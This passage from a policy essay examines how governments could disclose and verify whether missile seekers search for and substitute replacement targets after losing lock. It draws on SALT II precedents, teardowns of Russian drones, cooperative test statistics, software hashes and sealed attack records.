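None of this gives outsiders a right to information about a seeker. Neither Jurist nor Løvold reports any commitment on transparency or verification. When the chair of the expert group presented the September report to governments preparing for the conference, he or she summarized its coverage of the description of autonomous weapons, the laws of war, human control, risk reduction and accountability. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the summary did not mention disclosure between states or checks on one another's weapons. Governments could still add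 such measures during the next two years. Voluntary disclosure might suit the United States better than a treaty.

### Four questions about an upgrade

A useful disclosure could be short. The example form below, which no government has adopted, is filled in for an older seeker and two invented upgrades.

| Question | Older seeker | Upgrade meant to find the original truck | Upgrade that accepts a replacement |
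|---|---|---|---|
| After losing its target, can the seeker search for it by class? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do its rules let it attack an object known to be different from the chosen one? | No | No | Yes |
| What does it do when it can't tell which object the operator chose? | Coasts and may miss or drift | Attacks the likeliest candidate | Attacks any suitable candidate |
| Can the operator turn the function off? | No such function | Yes, before launch | Yes, before launch |

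The third question is the most informative because its answer reveals whether the seeker is guessing among similar trucks. A maker could truthfully answer "no" to the second even if the seeker often guesses wrong, because it never attacks a truck that it has identified as the wrong one.

An American programme should already have most of the answers, since the directive covers what a weapon does when it can't complete an attack as intended and requires clear procedures for operators to turn functions on and off. The form also avoids Turkey's objection, since it doesn't require source code or training data.

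However, short answers leave out a lot. Two seekers might both "end the attack when unsure", even if one stops below 80% confidence and the other only below 20%. A published threshold would mean little unless the form also recorded whether the software can reject every candidate.

The answers can also go out of date quickly. The directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy software can be "rapidly reprogrammed" on new data, so an accurate answer might be wrong within months. Each form would need a date, a software version and a promise to amend it when an answer changes. Whether outsiders could check the answers is a separate problem.

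Most published proposals for building confidence are broader than the form. A global commission of experts recommended a permanent international dialogue on military AI and a network of specialists to spread knowledge, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. A dialogue could help governments agree on what "reacquisition" means, which they would need to do before comparing answers. But officials could take part without learning whether a particular missile can switch from one truck to another. Bode and Watts's call for states to publish more about loitering munitions is closer to the form.

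### Would disclosure help an adversary?

Armed forces have a serious reason to keep these answers secret. In Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, the Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described limits on military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government might prefer that everyone accept limits, but fears that a less careful enemy will exploit its restraint.

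That argument applies less directly to disclosure, because a state that fills in the form keeps its weapons and all their functions. Its only loss is the advantage an enemy gains from the information, which is probably small for three of the questions. An enemy who learns that operators can switch off class search still doesn't know whether it is on, and armies already have to prepare for missiles that can find a target again.

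The third question is more sensitive, and a public answer would mainly hurt the more cautious designs. Suppose smoke breaks the lock in 20 of every 100 attacks, and a cautious seeker ends half of those attacks because it can't identify the right truck. If an enemy learns this and uses smoke twice as often, the seeker abandons 20 attacks instead of 10. A seeker that always attacks the most likely truck would have no such weakness to disclose, so a public form could give armies a reason to prefer that design.

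Secrecy may not last long in a war anyway. Investigators read the recognition software in the Russian Molniya drone after it crashed in Zaporizhzhia, and an enemy who recovers an intact seeker might learn far more than the form would reveal. But this argument is weaker in peacetime, when missiles may sit in storage for years without an adversary obtaining one.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish the answers to the first, second and fourth questions and share the third only in confidence, perhaps with a parliamentary committee or with other governments that do the same. The public would then know whether a missile is allowed to take a replacement target, but not how often it might hit one by mistake.

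## Could an outsider detect the change?

Other governments would have little reason to trust published answers about a seeker unless they could check some of them. A missile looks the same before and after a software update that adds target recognition. Taking a captured seeker apart can show that it could recognise targets, and sometimes that it carried software to do so. It is much harder to establish whether a seeker switches to a second truck after losing the first, and the best methods depend on help from the government that owns it.

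| Evidence | Access an outsider needs | The most it normally shows |
|---|---|---|
| Outside appearance | Photographs or satellite images | The type of weapon |
| Captured hardware | A wreck or an intact weapon | What the seeker could run, and sometimes what it did run |
| Observed strikes | Video, witnesses or sensors nearby | What the weapon hit and how it flew |
| Cooperative test | A working seeker and the owner's consent | How often that seeker substitutes in the tested conditions |
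| Software inspection | The code, or a fingerprint of it | The rules in the code, or whether two seekers run the same version |
| Engagement records | Sealed data from the owner | Which target the operator chose |

### Bombers that had to look different

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with aircraft. The SALT II treaty (1979) capped each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, a heavy bomber type, as tankers. Without a special rule, the Americans would have had to count them as bombers or take Moscow's word that they were only tankers.

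SALT II addressed this problem with "functionally related observable differences", visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can do a heavy bomber's job. A tanker's lack of bomb-bay doors would be a simple example. Moscow agreed to give all 31 tankers such differences within six months of the treaty taking effect. Each side had to be able to check them by "national technical means", such as its own satellites. Neither country ratified the treaty, so the six months never formally began, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

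The rule made sense because the visible feature and the function were physically connected. Turning a tanker back into a bomber takes work on the airframe, which the other side might notice. A software update changes what a seeker does without changing anything visible to a satellite, or even to an inspector standing beside the missile.

SALT II also accepted a weaker kind of marker. An existing heavy bomber did not count as a carrier of long-range cruise missiles if it looked different from the carriers, even if the difference didn't affect what it could carry. Governments could copy this by painting a band on every missile whose software can't search for a new target, but the band would still be there after a technician loaded software that can.

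Cruise missiles were a closer parallel to today's seekers. The editor Robert O'Neill, introducing Huisken's monograph on their role in the SALT II talks, wrote that nobody could reliably deduce a cruise missile's range or warhead type from its exterior, its test flights or the aircraft carrying it. This ambiguity made cruise missiles one of the most contentious issues in the negotiations. The treaty dealt with it partly by counting every cruise missile of a type as long-range if one had flown more than 600 km in a test.

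A similar rule for seekers would count every missile of a type once one of them had accepted a replacement target in a test. However, foreign observers would have to recognise that this had happened. They might see a missile hit a truck without knowing which truck the operator had locked onto, and much of the testing could take place indoors.

### One set of hardware for both kinds of mission

Opening the missile may not reveal the change, because the hardware may be the same. Teledyne FLIR advertises that its drone software supports both assisted and fully autonomous missions on "a common hardware baseline". A customer can switch from a system in which a person approves each attack to one in which nobody does "through software configuration", without redesigning the hardware. In April 2026, the company announced an upgrade to the same software, with this range of missions, for use in guided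 weapons as well as drones (Teledyne FLIR, 2026).

An inspector who opened two of these weapons could therefore find the same camera and processor in both, even if only one waits for an operator. The parts show what the weapon could do, but not whether target recognition software is installed or how well it works. FLIR has an interest in making its product sound flexible, but captured Russian drones support the general point.

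Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) argues that the absence of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence that a weapon lacks autonomous capabilities, though finding one is not conclusive evidence that the weapon is autonomous. This is reasonable for learned recognition, which takes a lot of computing. It is less reliable for simpler methods, since the Harpy could already select radars in the 1990s and Raytheon's 1999 patent described using stored reference images to reacquire a target by class.

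### What investigators found in the Lancet

Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reviews published photographs and accounts of Lancets that Ukrainians had recovered. One teardown, from March 2023, found a Jetson, a small computer that Nvidia sells for running AI. Faragasso's key findings state that the Jetson lets the Lancet "autonomously seek and track specific objects". He later writes that Russian designers could program it to identify possible targets and pass the information to an operator on the ground, which is aided target cueing. A photograph of the circuit board is consistent with both descriptions.

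People's accounts have been more informative than the parts. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites an interview in which a Lancet operator described switching on a feature called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" on the final approach. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, image-analysis software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA, offers for its civilian drones. The operator's account suggests the software helps finish an attack that a person has started, but leaves unclear what happens if the target disappears.

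Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2026 that an operator guides the Lancet in real time and that Russia is trying to add elements of autonomous guidance using Jetson-based modules (UNN, *The GUR confirmed Lancet debris during a Russian attack*). If so, the Lancet had by then carried a suitable computer for about three years without becoming autonomous.

Finding an Nvidia computer in a wreck doesn't establish that the software selected a target, because reconnaissance drones, which don't attack targets, also carry Nvidia computers. The American lawyer Mitch Jackson searched Ukraine's public database of parts from Russian weapons, which held 6,377 component records on November 13, 2026. In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) reports nine Nvidia entries, from reconnaissance drones, Lancets, other attack drones and a cruise missile.

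Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, which runs the database, seems to accept this limit. When it found a Jetson in the new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, it said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI (*War&Sanctions*, 2026).

### The V2U loses its modem

Investigators have learned more from the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, because they could compare drones from different months. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports the Ukrainian finding that it can search for and select targets by itself. But UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* explains that the early version also had a manual mode, in which an operator controlled it through a Ukrainian mobile-phone network. The same airframe could therefore attack a target chosen by either an operator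 or the drone itself.

According to CSIS, V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained cellular modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. Nobody could have flown the later drones by remote control, so the missing modem is some of the best publicly available hardware evidence.

A drone with no radio might be flying to fixed coordinates, as many cruise missiles do, so investigators also need to find recognition software before they can conclude that it picks its own targets. CSIS reports that the V2U drone runs a publicly available object detector, but adds that it recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". Those statements are hard to reconcile, because such a detector normally assigns each object to a class. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking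 targets in Ukraine* makes the more cautious claim that the drone could detect and engage Ukrainian forces if its models "have been effectively trained".

Kallenborn treats a drone's inability to receive remote input as strong evidence that it operated autonomously. That inference holds for a drone that takes off without a target, but not for a missile that an operator locks onto a target before launch, since many such missiles have never had a data link. If a missile has no receiver, nobody could have corrected it in flight, but its seeker could equally be an old contrast tracker or one that selects replacement targets.

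Drones in the Molniya family can differ in whether they recognize targets. CSIS describes the ordinary version as following a contrasting, moving object after an operator locks onto it, without classifying the object. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried recognition software. Meduza's summary of the New York Times investigation, *NYT* (2026), adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two such drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the fatal one, so readers have to rely on the officials' account of what was inside it.

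Investigators might find the list of classes in a wreck's software, and perhaps the rule the seeker follows after break-lock, neither of which they could learn from the hardware. Kallenborn warns, however, that encryption and self-destruct functions can prevent this, especially with sophisticated military drones.

Chance also affects what investigators can examine, because a weapon that works usually destroys itself. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a drone that Ukrainians could study partly because electronic warfare brought it down before it reached and locked onto its target.

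### What a strike reveals

Observers of an attack can see behaviour that they couldn't detect by examining a circuit board. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions faster than a person could manage, and for large groups of drones that change their behaviour together when something unexpected happens. This shared response is a more useful sign than coordinated movement alone, because preprogrammed routes can also keep hundreds of drones moving together.

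CSIS describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection by a group, but a person may have redirected the drones. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered over the next two months still had modems, and operators could take manual control of the early version. The same behaviour from that autumn's drones, which had no modems, would have been much stronger evidence of autonomous selection.

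Substitution is even harder to observe, because an outsider rarely knows which object the operator locked onto, and drift can look the same from the ground.

Many strikes together could reveal that a missile has gained some way of finding lost targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that the older seeker hits a vehicle in 20% of attacks where thick smoke interrupts the flight, and an upgraded one does so in 60%. An observer who sees six hits in ten such attacks has evidence about 46 times as likely with the upgrade as without it:

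(0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴) / (0.2⁶ × 0.8⁴) ≈ 46

An observer who had put the chance of an upgrade at 10% would now put it at about 84%. In practice, few outsiders could identify ten comparable attacks or know how the older seeker performs in smoke. The evidence also supports only reacquisition in general, since it doesn't distinguish a seeker that finds the same truck from one that finds a different truck.

### Lock one truck, hide it, show another

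A cooperative test can distinguish a seeker with learned target recognition from one without it. Inspectors watch an operator lock an unarmed seeker onto a truck. They hide the truck behind a screen, bring out another of the same type, and record whether the seeker resumes tracking. The inspectors need to see where the seeker points, but not its code.

A clean record limits how often the seeker could be substituting. If n independent trials produce no substitutions, the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

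upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3 divided by n.

| Trials without a substitution | 95% upper bound on the substitution rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The bound is the highest rate that the results leave reasonably plausible. A seeker that substituted 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of getting through 30 trials without a substitution. At a 5% rate, the chance would be about 21%, so 30 trials are a weak test of a seeker that makes this mistake occasionally.

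If an army fires 1,000 missiles and smoke breaks the lock in 200 of the attacks, a substitution rate of 10% would mean 20 missiles attacking the wrong object, while a rate of 1% would mean two. Whether that difference justifies running 300 trials depends on who is likely to be near the targets.

The result also depends on what else the inspectors show the seeker. A contrast tracker that is coasting may accept any object of suitable brightness where it expects the target to reappear, so a switch to the second truck does not by itself prove that the seeker recognises trucks. Inspectors should sometimes bring back the original truck, and sometimes present a warm panel of about the same size. Under ideal conditions, the results would look like this:

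| Seeker | Original truck returns | Second truck appears | Warm panel appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast tracker, object at the predicted spot | Resumes | Resumes | Resumes |
| Search by class match | Resumes | Resumes | Ignores |
| Search by instance match | Resumes | Ignores | Ignores |
| No search, or search switched off | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

A record of no substitutions can mislead, as the bottom row shows. A seeker that ignores everything, including the original truck, may have no search function, or someone may have turned the function off for the day.

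The formula assumes independent trials, which are harder to arrange than repeated ones. If inspectors run ten scenes 30 times each, and the seeker always reacts the same way to the same scene, their 300 trials amount to only ten independent ones, and the upper bound is 26% rather than 1%. Varying the trucks, distances, backgrounds and weather makes the trials more independent, but it also teaches the inspectors more about the seeker's weaknesses, which its owner may not accept.

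Even a well-designed test covers only the conditions it includes. Recognition scores can fall by half or more in a new place or at a new range, so a seeker that reliably tells two trucks apart at 500 metres on a dry range may confuse them at 2 km in rain. The result also covers only the seekers that inspectors tested. If 10% of a large stockpile is different, testing 30 missiles drawn at random gives about a 96% chance of including at least one that differs. Testing one missile 300 times gives very precise information about that missile but not about the rest of the stockpile.

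The software version matters most, because each retraining can change how the seeker classifies two similar trucks. A result from March may not apply to the version the army installs in April.

### Reading the software, or taking its fingerprint

Inspecting the code could avoid some of these limits. Inspectors might find a rule that lets the seeker accept any truck after break-lock, without running hundreds of trials to trigger it. The trained part of the software has no such rules, so they would still need tests to learn how often it mistakes one truck for another.

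In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann, two physicists who favour a treaty, called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. They expected governments to reject attempts to do so as far too intrusive. Altmann added in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that even if inspectors examined the program and found nothing wrong, its owner could quickly replace it with a modified version.

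The central difficulty with inspecting any software is that someone can change it afterwards in minutes and leave no visible trace. Inspectors who count tanks can expect their count to change little within a week, because building more takes time.

A software fingerprint, called a hash, partly deals with this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. Inspectors could record the hash of the version they tested and later check whether other missiles give the same hash, without the owner having to show them the code.

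A matching hash shows that two missiles carry identical software at the moment of the check. It doesn't show whether the software works well, so inspectors also need to test it. The hash has to cover everything that affects the seeker's choices, including the trained model and the settings, and inspectors need a trusted way to read it. The software could still be changed between visits.

Legitimate updates would also cause problems, because any change to the software changes its hash, whether it corrects a spelling mistake on the display or allows replacement targets. Inspectors would have to repeat the tests after every update or accept the owner's description of what had changed. Repeating the full test each time would probably be unworkable for an army that retrains its software every few weeks.

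### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 to stop trying to prove in advance what a weapon can't do. Their scheme checks afterwards whether a person controlled a particular attack. It works in five steps:

1. The operator's console stores the pictures the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
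2. A "glass box", whose workings are open to inspection, stores a hash of that record with the time of the attack command. Gubrud and Altmann call the pair a use of force identifier.
3. The console sends the identifier to another glass box on the armed vehicle, which separately records when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the identifiers during regular visits, while the government keeps the records themselves.
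5. If someone questions an attack, the government hands over the record and the organisation recalculates the hash. A match means that nobody has altered the record since the attack.

The times also matter, because a command issued after the vehicle fired can't have caused the shot. Anyone who stole the organisation's database would get only meaningless strings of characters.

A digital signature can add evidence of who sealed a record, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Gubrud and Altmann suggest making the weapon work only with physical keys that the operator and commander must guard. They concede that it is difficult to prove who gave a command.

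Altmann's 2024 version adds a delay, so that enemies can't learn anything useful during the fighting. The organisation would ask for records perhaps months later, choosing attacks either at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a very fast reaction or more separate groups of drones than operators could plausibly control. Random checks can be fairly efficient. If 20 of 1,000 attacks broke the rules, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time.

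Altmann considers the extra cost negligible, since armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks. He also suggests that governments could begin before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. But he acknowledges that researchers still have to study possible cheating systematically and test the whole scheme.

The scheme suits a drone that fires a weapon and flies home with its glass box better than a missile that an operator locks onto a target before launch, because the missile would destroy its glass box on impact. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann proposes sending the data to the control station before impact, but a missile without a data link can't do that, so its record would end at launch.

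A launch record would also make some target substitutions look proper, because it documents the operator's choice and not what the missile hit. If the missile lost the truck the operator had chosen and hit another, the record would still show a person choosing a truck and firing at it, with all the required signatures.

The same record is much more useful when combined with evidence from the ground, because it shows what the operator locked onto, which people watching a strike usually don't know. Suppose the record shows the operator locking onto a truck in an empty field, and photographs show the missile's crater beside another truck at a market 400 metres away. Investigators would then know that the missile hit something the operator had not chosen. They would still have to work out whether the tracker had drifted or the seeker had searched for another truck. Testing the same software version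 could help them do so.

### How much checking is enough?

*AI Verification* (2021), from the Georgetown research centre CSET, quotes a standard that American officials have often used for nuclear treaties. Under this standard, set by the former US deputy defence secretary Paul Nitze, verification is effective if one side can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Records that arrive months later would fail this test if an enemy secretly upgraded thousands of missiles just before a war. They could still be good enough for a rule meant to protect civilians, where the aim is to discourage careless attacks and establish who was responsible.

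States have made many arms agreements without a reliable way to detect violations. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. The centre presents this as a warning to people who are optimistic about governing AI. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But armies probably lose little by giving up those weapons, whereas most would want a missile that can find its target again after smoke has hidden it.

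Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, writes in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026) that he supports arms control if it is enforceable, but can't see how to draw a line between the autonomous systems that already exist and those that a treaty would ban. Seekers that reacquire targets illustrate this difficulty, since a single software rule might separate a permitted missile from a banned one. A duty to keep launch records would avoid part of the problem, because it could apply to every missile that an operator locks onto a target, regardless of the missile's software.
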